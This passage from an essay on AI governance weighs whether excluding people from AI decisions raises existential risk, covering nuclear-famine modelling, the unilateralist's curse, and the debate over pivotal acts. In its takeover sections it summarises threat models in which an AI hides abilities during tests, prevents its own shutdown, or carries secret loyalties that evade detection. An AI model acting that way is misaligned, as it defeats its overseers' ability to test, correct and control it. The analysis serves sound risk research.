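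Who should take part is less obvious. In a review of 25 studies of participation in American forest management, ten concluded that including a broad range of people helped and six found that it got in the way. Small groups can discuss an issue seriously, but they leave out people such as drivers and deer lovers. A random sample of the public solves part of this problem, but it may not include anyone with the power to wreck the agreement. In Burkina Faso, it was the officers who commanded the police who had not consented.

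Nearly all this evidence concerns people living under one government, which can enforce a settlement and punish those who attack it. An American who loses a dispute over petrol or deer can sue, and will usually obey the court. None of the studies involved rival states, which may be deciding whether to race or attack and have no such court above them. Students felt better about their work goals after a hearing, but this gives us little reason to think that a hearing would reassure the Chinese or American government.

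## Could such conflict end in extinction or permanent collapse?

The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of everyone alive, and the world's population soon recovered. A race, a riot or a war over AI could also be terrible without threatening humanity's survival. To cause extinction or permanent collapse, such a conflict would have to do more damage than any in history, so the step from conflict to existential catastrophe has the least evidence of any in the argument.

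A war over AI could become nuclear, or hurried developers could release a system they have misjudged. A small group might also use AI to seize power permanently, though that might not involve open conflict.

### Measuring a risk factor

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk factor more exactly. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview, he imagined a button that would rule out war between great powers for the next century. The size of the risk factor is the difference between total existential risk with and without the button pressed. Ord guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of the total, which he put at one in six, so great-power war would contribute about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He expected this reduction to come from countries cooperating more on other dangers and building fewer weapons.

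The contributions of different factors can overlap. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster that needs both a war scare and a rushed AI project. Preventing either would remove the whole 2%, so each factor contributes 2% even though the total is only 2%. Exclusion would raise the risk largely through races and wars, so most of its contribution is already counted in theirs. If exclusion accounted for a tenth of the danger from great-power war, its contribution through war would be about 1 in 600 on Ord's figures.

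A button that ends exclusion is also harder to imagine than one that ends war, because a world without exclusion could be one where everyone gets a hearing or one where everyone has a veto. Ord warns that people can abuse the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, since almost any good cause, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little. Those who favour public participation for other reasons should be especially careful about this.

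### From an air strike to a famine

Suppose a state bombs a rival's data centres because it expects the rival to dominate it later. Several more things would have to happen before this threatened humanity:

1. The rival retaliates, and neither side backs down.
2. One side uses nuclear weapons, and the other responds with its own.
3. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out.
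4. The soot blocks sunlight for years, so the world cools and harvests fail.
5. Countries stop exporting food, and much of the world starves.
6. The survivors die out or never rebuild.

Modelling from 2022 combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine:

| War | Weapons used on cities | Killed by the blasts | Without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
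| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and others | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses the same range for the famine and estimates that changes in ultraviolet light would cause more than 75,000 extra deaths in some cases, far fewer than the famine would.

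How many people starve depends heavily on what the survivors do. In the largest war modelled, food production falls by about 85% in the worst year, and switching to cold-tolerant crops could roughly double what is left. In other models, the world could feed everyone if countries kept trading and quickly expanded production of foods such as seaweed and greenhouse crops.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an even worse case, in which all farming stops at once. At least some countries might be able to make enough food from microbes and chemicals before their stored food ran out. For the United States, this would take about 16% of its annual natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. A country that had just lost its largest cities would probably struggle to build those factories, or to get help from other countries during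 a world war.

Scientists disagree most about step 3. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split dating to the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons mostly don't. Ross points out that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, but also that the scientists who first studied the cooling wanted to warn the public about nuclear war. We can't infer from either side's motives how much soot a burning city would produce, and nobody knows how well modern cities would burn.

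The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) mostly avoids taking sides. It finds that uncertainty builds up at every step between the explosions and the famine. Its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as the war that leaves 5.3 billion people without food. It also judges that countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

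Even the worst of these estimates falls well short of extinction. The 2022 modelling used the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would still be alive two years after the largest war. Australia's wheat harvest might hardly shrink. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND describes looking with two colleagues for ways AI could kill everyone. They concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive, because humans are so numerous and spread out.

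Permanent collapse is harder to rule out, because nobody knows whether the survivors could rebuild an industrial society. But a billion people with books and scrap metal would have a much better start than their ancestors did, so recovery seems more likely than not.

The war might still leave humanity unable to deal with the next threat. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, see this as a more plausible danger than extinction from the war itself. Ord doubts that such double catastrophes add much risk, because two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. But the two catastrophes wouldn't be independent in a war over AI, since both sides would probably be rushing to finish their systems while they fought.

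A war could also involve worse weapons. Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design a combination of germs that would kill nearly everyone it infected, though isolated communities would be hard to reach. In a 2022 model of great-power war, more than 99% of the existential risk came from weapons nobody has built yet. The model's creator guessed all its probabilities, so it is weak evidence about future weapons, but it fits the view that nuclear weapons alone would probably not be enough.

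### A system released too soon

Critch and Krueger sort the ways AI could lead to extinction into two tiers. Tier 1 contains the fatal events themselves, in which an AI system comes into use that humanity can neither stop nor survive. Tier 2 contains social conditions that make those events more likely. These include a development race, an economy that no longer needs people, people who grow weaker because machines do everything for them, and public debate too poor to deal with the danger.

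They divide Tier 1 by what the developers knew and wanted:

| Type of fatal event | Example |
|---|---|
| No single team is responsible | One group's AI gains a missing ability from code that another group has published |
| The developers don't see how powerful the system is | The system hides some of its abilities during tests |
| The developers wrongly think its aims are compatible with human survival | They use it to improve the world, and it has other aims |
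| The system gets out against their wishes | Hackers steal it and run it |
| The developers release it deliberately | A military group hopes to control it and threaten its enemies |

Critch and Krueger argue that a race makes all five more likely. Suppose a company needs three months to test a system but expects a rival to launch in one. It runs a third of the tests, sees no problems, and releases the system. Over the next year, customers put the system in charge of factories, power stations and research. The skipped tests would have shown that it pursues production targets regardless of the harm. By the time the company notices, the system can prevent a shutdown, and it keeps expanding industry until the planet is too hot or polluted for people to live on. This can happen without any hostility toward humans, because they can survive only in a narrow range of conditions and the system has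 no reason to preserve those conditions.

Conflict could also make a system fatal after its release. Critch and Krueger describe a system that is safe only because people can control it or withstand its effects. A war then destroys people's resources or their ability to coordinate, and they can no longer survive what the system does, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

Vermeer's team was more sceptical about extinction from AI. They concluded that an AI would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help, hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. They thought each of their scenarios would be immensely hard to carry out, and that none could happen by accident. One scenario involved secretly producing a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. The Existential Risk Observatory,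 a group that studies such dangers, replied that if humans had permanently lost control, an AI could spend as long as it liked on its plans.

That is a good answer to the objection that extinction would take too long, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain or keep control, which is where most of the difficulty lies. However, Vermeer's team looked at deliberate attempts to kill everyone, while Critch and Krueger also worry about an AI that destroys the conditions for human life as a side effect. An AI that controlled enough industry might cause extinction without aiming for it.

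Even if such an accident is possible, a race adds to the risk only if slower developers would have avoided it. If nobody knows how to make a very powerful system safe, a careful team might release the same fatal system a few years later. The mathematical models of racing can't show whether slower development would prevent the accident, because they are built on the assumption that a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Testing that assumption would require knowing how often extra time lets developers catch a fatal flaw, and there are no cases from which to estimate this.

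### Taking power without a war

Seizing a country has usually required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, and two colleagues argued that AI could remove this obstacle. They described three ways it might happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
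- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company trains its systems to serve them in a way that tests don't detect. The army and the government then buy those systems.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use it to overpower everyone else.

None of these requires a rival to race or attack. Most people might not know that anything was happening until it was too late to resist. On this route, therefore, exclusion does harm directly, without first causing conflict.

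Strikes, lawsuits and foreign threats make a war or a rushed release more likely, but they could also stop a small group from taking over. The conflict argument implies that the world would be safest if outsiders didn't resist at all, yet that would make it much easier for a would-be dictator to seize power.

A coup is an existential catastrophe only if its effects are permanent and drastic. Past dictators died, quarrelled with their generals or lost wars. AI might remove those limits too, for example by watching everyone constantly or carrying out a dead ruler's orders indefinitely. The group would also have to control the whole world or prevent any other country from ever challenging it. In the 2022 model of great-power war, the chance of this kind of takeover was only 1 in 10,000 even if there was a war, based on a 1% chance of a worldwide totalitarian government and a 1% chance that it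 would last for ever. Both numbers were guesses, and the model didn't cover a coup in peacetime.

Barnett and Scher treat this kind of permanent bad outcome, which they call lock-in, as a separate danger from war and loss of control. They rate the risk of lock-in high if the US government races to control AI by itself, and medium in their other three scenarios, including an international halt. They favour the halt, so their ratings aren't neutral, but they don't think even wide agreement between countries would make lock-in unlikely.

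The risk of permanent dictatorship is arguably the strongest reason to worry about a few people deciding alone. But the link is partly true by definition, because a permanent dictatorship excludes nearly everyone from decisions. Under Critch's narrower definition, such a dictatorship isn't an existential risk.

### Protest and terrorism

Riots, arson and shootings can kill people and delay projects, but there is no known way for them to cause extinction unless they help cause one of the disasters above. For instance, somebody might sabotage a data centre, and its owners' government might blame a foreign power and retaliate. Threats could drive a company to work in secret, where outsiders couldn't catch its mistakes. A government might also use an attack as an excuse to take emergency powers and never give them up.

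Engineered disease is the possible exception. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that advances in biology could one day let small groups cause a global catastrophe. They mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to weaponize anthrax and attacked people with nerve agent. But the cult had a near-apocalyptic ideology, and its attacks had nothing to do with exclusion from decisions about technology. People who attack AI companies because they fear extinction have a reason to avoid causing it.

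### What the published estimates rest on

Ord estimates the total existential risk over a century at one in six, including one in ten from AI that doesn't share human aims and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. He has since written that the chance of a nuclear war starting has gone up. In a 2008 survey, experts on global catastrophes gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100.

Professional forecasters tend to be less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the typical expert on AI risk gave 3%. For extinction from nuclear weapons, the figures were about 0.07% and 0.55%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

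According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38% and 51% of 2,778 AI researchers in a survey gave at least a 10% chance of advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad, depending on the question's wording. The wording changed the answers enough that many of the researchers probably don't have a settled estimate.

None of these figures is about a war over AI. The 2022 model comes closest. It gives a 35% chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100 and a 1–2% chance that such a war leads to an existential disaster by then. Some academics complained that the model left out important feedback effects, such as new weapons making countries more hostile, and its author agreed.

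All of these estimates are judgements. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them, but there are no past cases of AI destroying civilisation to count. Ord claims only that his figures are in the right order of magnitude, and critics think some of them are too high. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars is weak evidence that they can predict something that has never happened. The estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but we can't tell from them whether the true figure is closer to 10% or 0.1%.

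### Multiplying the links

To estimate the whole chain, we need a probability for each link, given that the earlier ones have happened. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people decide alone | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Those left out feel seriously threatened | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| They race dangerously or attack | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| This causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
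| **All four** | **0.0015%** | **0.24%** | **4.3%** |

In the middle column, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 gives 0.0024, or about 1 in 400. No single step looks far-fetched, but the total is small because every step has to happen. The high total is nearly 3,000 times the low one, although a reasonable person could defend the numbers in either column. Much of that gap comes from the last step, which has the least evidence.

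As in the earlier formula, only the risk that exclusion adds should count. With the middle numbers, those left out race dangerously or attack 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3). If they would still do so 10% of the time when they had a say, exclusion accounts for 5 percentage points, and the added risk is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02, which is 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. The risk of a quiet takeover would add to this.

A risk of 1 in 1,250 would still matter a great deal. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive today, the expected loss would be more than six million lives, not counting anyone born later. The chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000, and governments pay astronomers to look for such asteroids. Giving rivals a say could therefore be worthwhile if it took little money or effort, even if it almost certainly made no difference.

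## Can a small group acting alone be safer than a broad process?

Consulting more people takes longer and lets more people say no. If a small group could prevent a catastrophe, a broad process might get everyone killed by blocking the group or slowing it down. This is probably the best argument against broad input, and some people who worry about AI think it describes humanity's situation. But a group that was wrong about the danger or its ability to prevent it could feel as confident as one that was right. Acting alone is therefore likely to be safer only in an emergency too short for anyone else to check the group's judgement.

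### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five governments can each afford to cool the planet, and all of them want what is best for humanity. Cooling would do more harm than good, but each government has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding in favour of it. If any of them may act alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one will cool the planet, because all five decide correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

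Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The *unilateralist's curse* is that when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most over-optimistic one tends to decide for all, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

A majority vote would lower the chance of a wrong decision to 0.9%, because three of the five governments would have to make the same mistake. If all five had to agree, the chance would be 0.001%.

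But giving every government a veto can be just as dangerous as letting each one act alone. Suppose that cooling would save a billion lives, and each of five governments has an independent 90% chance of recognising this. If all five must agree, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone.

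| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Vital act gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

If harmful and vital proposals are equally common, unanimity beats a majority vote only when wrongly going ahead is at least 47 times as bad as wrongly holding back. That might be true of an experiment that could start a pandemic, but not if holding back could also mean extinction. In that case, a majority vote is better than either alternative.

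Vetoes also do more damage as more actors hold them. If all 193 members of the UN had one, and each had an independent 1% chance of using it wrongly, at least one would block a vital act 86% of the time.

These figures assume that the actors err independently. Suppose instead that half the time all five rely on the same study, so they are either all right or all wrong. The chance of a harmful act then falls from 41% to 25% if any one of them may act alone, but rises from 0.9% to 5.4% under majority voting and from 0.001% to 5% under unanimity. If the five always shared the same mistake, the chance would be 10% under every rule.

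So a larger group helps only to the extent that its members think differently. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in an endnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that majority voting can still work when votes are somewhat correlated, and that voters need to be right more than half the time on average. The heads of AI companies read much of the same research and hire from one another, so a vote among five of them might be little more reliable than one person's opinion. Adding outsiders would help more, unless the outsiders were usually wrong. If each voter had only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

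### Close calls and careful actors

The unilateralist's curse is worst when an act's harm is small compared with the errors actors make in judging its value. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If the harm is only as large as a typical error, each actor has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit, and with four actors there is about a 50% chance that at least one goes ahead. If the harm is three times as large as a typical error, the chance that anyone goes ahead is below 1% even with five actors.

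People could make this mistake even about extinction, because the risk of error depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors in estimating it, and estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that society already manages the curse in many areas. For example, a chemist can safely send a promising malaria drug on to trials even if it may have side effects, because the trials exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three.

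Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it. Suppose 15 scientists are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each one's impression is right 75% of the time. A careful scientist would reason that her decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent, and that their silence suggests they saw a problem. She would usually hold back, even if the paper looked good to her.

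*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calculates that if a wrong decision either way is equally bad, she should publish about 15% of the times that she likes the paper. If all 15 follow this rule, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper falls from 99% to about 43%, but they also suppress a good paper about 18% of the time. A simple majority vote would reduce both error rates to less than 2%. Asking the others therefore works better than adjusting for the curse alone, at least when their errors are independent.

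The model also leaves out the self-interest of real governments and companies. A state might veto a good plan to get a concession on something else. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. But self-interest also makes acting alone more dangerous, since a company might release a risky system for profit.

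The majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues propose is also much narrower than broad input. Only those who could carry out the act get a vote, and they may favour it more than other people do. A country that thought climate engineering was a bad idea might never have developed the ability, so it would have no vote. The 2013 version adds that helping powerful groups coordinate can be bad for everyone else. For example, a cartel of mafia bosses would do less harm if its members kept walking out. Something similar might be true of a few AI companies that voted among themselves on what to impose on the world.

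### Does history favour the lone actor?

In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, though most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't. Galileo defied the Catholic Church. The world might well be worse off if people like them had waited for most of their peers to agree, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that general view.

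Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who failed. One who failed was Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a couple of dozen rabbits into Australia for hunting in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in the past deferred too much to authority, and that a bias towards acting alone may have offset this. Too much deference is probably less of a problem now than it was for Galileo, because scientists win prizes for being first and original.

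Ellsberg and Galileo also gave other people more of a say by spreading information that the authorities wanted to suppress, whereas a company that switched on a superintelligent system could leave everyone else without one.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer precedent. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms might lead to an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on one, so he confided in people he worked with. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project, though other scientists were thinking along the same lines, so Britain would probably have started one without him. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. He was a well-meaning expert who helped to start something dangerous because of a largely mistaken fear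 that an enemy would do it first.

### The case for a pivotal act

A *pivotal act* is a single action by one group, using advanced AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that somebody would have to carry one out. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone unless its makers got its aims right on the first serious attempt.
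2. Computing hardware is everywhere and knowledge keeps spreading. Two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too.
3. If all the big developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely all over the world.
4. A developer that builds only weak, safe systems does nothing to stop a reckless competitor.
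5. Therefore, while only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them has to use it for something drastic enough to stop the rest.

Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to make such a system safe, and that no action gentle enough to be safe would be strong enough to work. But he also thought the alternative was almost certain death for everyone, so he wrote that he would accept a system that could do the job if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

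Others who expect a pivotal act to be necessary respond to the objection that a few people would be deciding for everyone. They agree that a competent worldwide effort would be better, but since none exists, they think the duty falls to whoever happens to be in a position to act. They expect a committee to do badly because committees usually do. They think the group should end the immediate danger and then leave decisions about the future to a fairer process, rather than making its own values permanent.

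If the first four steps are right, this argument is hard to reject. Suppose waiting for broad agreement means a 95% chance of extinction, while acting alone means a 50% chance. Then the group should act, however unfair that is. But if waiting carries only a 10% risk, acting alone makes extinction five times as likely. The argument therefore depends on the risk of waiting, and informed people's estimates of that risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

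The unilateralist's curse also applies here. If several groups could carry out a pivotal act, the first to try would tend to be the one most pessimistic about waiting and most confident in its own system, and a mistake in either judgment could be fatal.

A group that promised to hand power back after a successful pivotal act would face a commitment problem, because nobody else could force it to keep its word. A rival state might therefore attack before the group was ready.

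### Fear of the plan

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He also thinks humanity should have ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to do it by force.

His main reason is that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff change jobs, so competitors would hear about it. They would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and would hurry to finish first to protect themselves or impose their own ideas about safety. Inside the company, people who had signed up to act against the world would find it hard to trust new colleagues. If they got a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them.

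Critch offers these as predictions, without evidence from any company that tried. They fit the race models, in which teams take more risks when they have more to fear from losing. One commenter on his later post argued that a group's earlier attitude would hardly matter, because a safe AGI would advise it well. That misses much of Critch's point, since the fear and the racing would come before anyone had a safe AGI to consult.

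Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts wrongly assumes that the company has to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

A commenter objected that people who favour pivotal acts have considered this option but don't expect outsiders to listen. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and that telling a company to leave the problem to the UN is no use if the company can't make the UN care.

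Events in 2026 provide some support for each side. US officials acted within days when they saw a specific danger in Fable 5. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. But Trump rejected the company heads' call for a slowdown, so outsiders can evidently understand a specific danger and still reject the broader solution.

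### Many hands instead of one

Two months after his first post, Critch proposed aiming for a *pivotal process*. Several companies and states would each carry out part of a large change, such as making the world's computers much harder for a rogue AI to take over. The result might be as drastic as a pivotal act's, but no single institution would impose it. Critch admitted that this would take a lot of coordination and might fail. He still thought it would be safer and more practical, because it would frighten companies and armies less and wouldn't change the whole world at once.

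Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run such a worldwide system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. These are fair questions. If the system needs every country to take part, somebody must eventually force the last ones to join, and those countries would have as little say as under a pivotal act. But the other countries would have agreed to it, and a country resisting most of the world's governments has less reason to fear that one company is about to rule everyone.

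By spring 2026 Yudkowsky was emphasizing legal limits on AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that violence by individuals can't stop superintelligence because a ban has to work everywhere. If one company closed, its researchers would move to others, and if one country banned data centres, companies would build them elsewhere. He wants a treaty that puts the most powerful AI chips under international supervision, and he wants governments to be prepared to use force against a country that defies it.

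This is consistent with his earlier argument. In both cases somebody has to stop everybody, but governments could sign a treaty before anyone builds AGI, and countries would know the rules in advance. He thinks this predictability makes lawful force less frightening. Critch had made a similar point about who should be able to shut AI down.

MIRI has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) concedes that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that this is true of many policies until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible. That may be right, but it leaves MIRI hoping that the treaty becomes possible in time, and people who favour pivotal acts doubt that it will.

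### Delay

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to cut their nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If Yudkowsky is right that five other groups would catch up within two years, nine years would be far too long to negotiate an agreement.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how dangerous each year of delay is. Suppose a lone group could end the danger from AI today, with a 10% chance of a fatal mistake. A vote among five such groups would cut that chance to 0.9%, but arranging it would take two years. Waiting would then be safer if the risk of catastrophe were below about 4.7% a year. If arranging the vote took nine years, the limit would be about 1.1% a year.

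Toby Ord estimates a one-in-ten chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. The danger is probably concentrated in a few years, and nobody can be sure when those years will be, so there may be less time for broad consultation than the average risk of about 0.1% a year suggests.

One participant in the debate over Critch's second post argued that careful developers will already be slower than reckless ones, so every added approval makes it more likely that a reckless one wins. The participant's example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of tests did much more harm.

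The argument is strong when the rules bind only careful developers. If everybody has to follow the same steps, the careful ones lose nothing relative to their competitors. A process can also allow quick decisions without leaving them to one group permanently. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the monitoring body could change the limits on AI training in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the member governments approved it. A small group might be able to handle many emergencies under a rule like that, but the rule wouldn't work for an act that nobody could undo after thirty days.

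### Secrets

Some information is too dangerous to put to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues (2013) imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air and must decide whether to publish the details. The public can't judge that question without learning the details, which would amount to publishing them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists instead imagine what other people would decide if they knew. That would be better than nothing, but people tend to assume that others would agree with them.

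In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which only four governments are thought to have known. Its staff acted alone, against the judgement of all four governments. They wanted to give the public more of a say by weakening the secrecy that let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to tell whether the staff were right.

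But the public seldom needs the technical details to decide whether a technology should be developed. Voters can decide whether anyone should build hydrogen bombs without knowing how to build one, and they could decide whether to permit a certain kind of AI research without seeing the code. When the details do matter, a government could share them with a varied group of outsiders who agree to keep them secret. This group would be small, but its members wouldn't all have to work for the project they are judging.

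### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some feared that a modified bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading American scientists called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match each kind of experiment to a level of laboratory security, and to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

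Bostrom and colleagues present the pause and the meeting as a way of lifting the unilateralist's curse, since the scientists held back until they could decide together. Many scientists still call Asilomar a success. Researchers kept to the pause, work resumed fairly quickly, and the US government based its rules on the agreement. No known epidemic followed. But the experiments also turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared, so a worse process might have had an equally good outcome.

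Critics objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments had judged the risks for everyone else. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the pause. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda, though the public might have cared about both.

One city then tried a broader process. In 1976, Harvard's plans for a new DNA laboratory alarmed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study the question. The panel heard from scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The process took about seven months. Residents with no background in the field reached nearly the same answer as the experts, and the delay did little obvious harm.

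Asilomar is much better evidence for a narrow process than for acting alone, because most of the people who could do the experiments took part or went along with the result. They also had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on government grants, and the work did not yet make much money. An AI company that paused for eight months could lose its customers and its best researchers to a competitor.

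### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A wider public might choose more risk than a small group of experts would. The American polls on AI suggest the opposite, since most people want more caution than they are getting. But opinion could change if AI began to cure major diseases, and people in poor countries might feel they had more to gain. A 75-year-old who cared only about her own lifespan would gain, on average, from a technology that had a 49% chance of killing everyone but otherwise doubled her remaining years, while the people who would never be born if everyone died could not vote on it.

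Someone who gives great weight to those future people might therefore prefer a small group that shares this concern. Cremer and Kemp (2024) think that would be a serious mistake. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that the most influential school of existential risk research combines three unusual beliefs: that humans should eventually become or give way to something better, that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, and that the far future matters more than the present. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of comfortable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably be surprised to see that grouped with extinction.

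Cremer and Kemp offer suggestive but limited evidence that these beliefs are rare. Only 23.6% of philosophers in one survey favoured judging acts by their consequences, which is a much broader view than the one Cremer and Kemp criticise. In a 2007 survey of an association that promotes human enhancement, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the typical respondent was in their early thirties. Neither survey measured what the general public wants. Cremer and Kemp also acknowledge that an unpopular belief can be true and that nearly everybody would agree that extinction is bad.

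Cremer and Kemp's argument is most convincing where safety conflicts with other things people value. Bostrom has suggested that preventing some catastrophes might require constant surveillance of everyone, which some people would accept and others would find appalling. Ord hopes that humanity can first make itself safe and only then reflect on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that the first step already involves choosing between values, and they ask who "we" are when Ord writes about steering humanity to safety. The same objection applies to a group that plans a pivotal act and promises to leave the future open. If it banned a technology that could have cured people now alive, it would already have made a major decision for them.

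One of their examples is out of date. They criticise Ord for recommending research into safe AGI rather than delaying or stopping its development. Many people in the field now want a delay or a halt, and on this question they seem closer to the American public than the heads of the AI companies are. But agreeing with the public on one issue doesn't give a small field the right to decide the others. Yudkowsky's willingness to accept almost a 50% chance of a billion deaths may follow from his beliefs about the alternative, but most of the people who might die don't share those beliefs.

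A more practical reason to involve others is to reduce what Critch and Krueger call idiosyncratic risk-taking. In Critch's story of the committee, the members block one another's gambles. Suppose five groups each have a favourite project with a 2% chance of causing extinction, and each would accept that risk only for its own project. If each group may act alone, all five projects go ahead and the total risk is 9.6%, whereas requiring a majority to approve each project would stop all five.

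This restraint could fail if three of the groups agreed to vote for one another's projects, which would bring the risk back up to 5.9%. They would do this only if each wanted its own project enough to accept the danger from the other two, so the committee would still restrain groups that cared less. Adding members who had no project of their own would make such deals harder.

Critch and Krueger also suggest letting every member of a varied committee order a powerful AI system to shut down. Each member would then have a veto over running the system, with the usual problems of vetoes. If each of five members independently had a 10% chance of panicking over a safe system, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would shut it down. But they could switch it on again the next day, so a false alarm would do far less harm than failing to stop a dangerous system, as long as no rival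 used the pause to get ahead.

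## Can rivals share control over advanced AI?

Shared control could weaken the main motives for conflict, because a state with a lasting share of a technology has less reason to race or attack. But rivals would have to agree on what a shared AI system should do, stop each other from stealing it, and keep to the agreement after one of them came to regret it. No rivals have done this with a technology as useful for both war and business as AI. In late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were still working out how to warn each other about accidents.

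### One agent with two owners

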